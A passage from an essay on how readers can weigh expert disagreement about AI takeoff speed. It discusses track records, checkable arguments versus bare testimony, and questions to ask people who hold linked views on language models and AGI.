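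Past predictions can provide such a basis. Goldman points out that only specialists can now say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Similarly, a reader who can't follow a technical argument about AI can still see which forecasts came true.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ingroup Deference* uses this reasoning to defend trusting effective altruists, who took possibilities from science fiction seriously before many of those possibilities began to happen. Effective altruists deserve credit for that, but it isn't a record of predicting takeoff. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that the early arguments for a fast takeoff had significant gaps, and that a number of people became more sympathetic to a slow takeoff after others published counterarguments.

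Nobody has a track record of predicting how fast AI goes from human level to superintelligence, because it hasn't happened yet. Companies that were right about scaling have earned some trust about language models, and critics who were wrong about what those models could do have lost some, but those records are weak evidence about who is right about the speed of a takeoff.

### When an author's allies stop mattering

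If a reader can check every step of an argument, learning who wrote it should not change how likely they think the claim is. In symbols, P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument). The author's reputation was useful only as a sign that good arguments existed, and the reader now has the argument. Anyone can run the computer check on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't matter that Alpöge works for Anthropic.

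Bare testimony is different because it gives readers no reasoning to check. Erdil gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. From those numbers alone, a reader can only ask how reliable each of them is, what interests they have and whose opinions they have absorbed. METR's assessment of Anthropic is also partly testimony, because readers can't check what was redacted.

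Most published arguments are somewhere in between. Each step may be sound, but the author may have left out contrary evidence, which a loyal member of a camp is more likely to do. The best remedy is to read an opponent's reply. Someone who reads Byrnes's essay together with Greenblatt's comments can see that the fourth step is the weak one without knowing Byrnes's allegiances.

Readers who can't judge either argument can at least notice which objections each side answers. Goldman considers this legitimate evidence of expertise, but he warns that a practiced debater can seem better informed than an expert who speaks slowly.

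### Questions for anyone who holds both views

Some people say that language models won't reach AGI and that no takeoff will be sudden. Others say that language models will reach AGI and that a sudden takeoff will follow. A reader should ask both groups the same questions.

1. **If you turned out to be wrong about language models, how likely would a sudden takeoff be?** If the probability changes, they should be able to explain what connects the two views. A person who has never considered the question may have picked up the second view along with the first.
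2. **Which claim, if it were false, would undermine both views?** If there is one, it deserves more attention than any number of examples that take it for granted.
3. **What can I check without trusting you or your allies?** A skeptic might name a task that today's kind of model should never manage. A believer might name a public measure that should start rising faster by a certain date.
4. **Where do you disagree with people who are usually on your side, and what convinced you?** Someone who can't think of a single case may still be right. But a reader who hears the same two views from that person and nine close allies should count them as little more than one witness.
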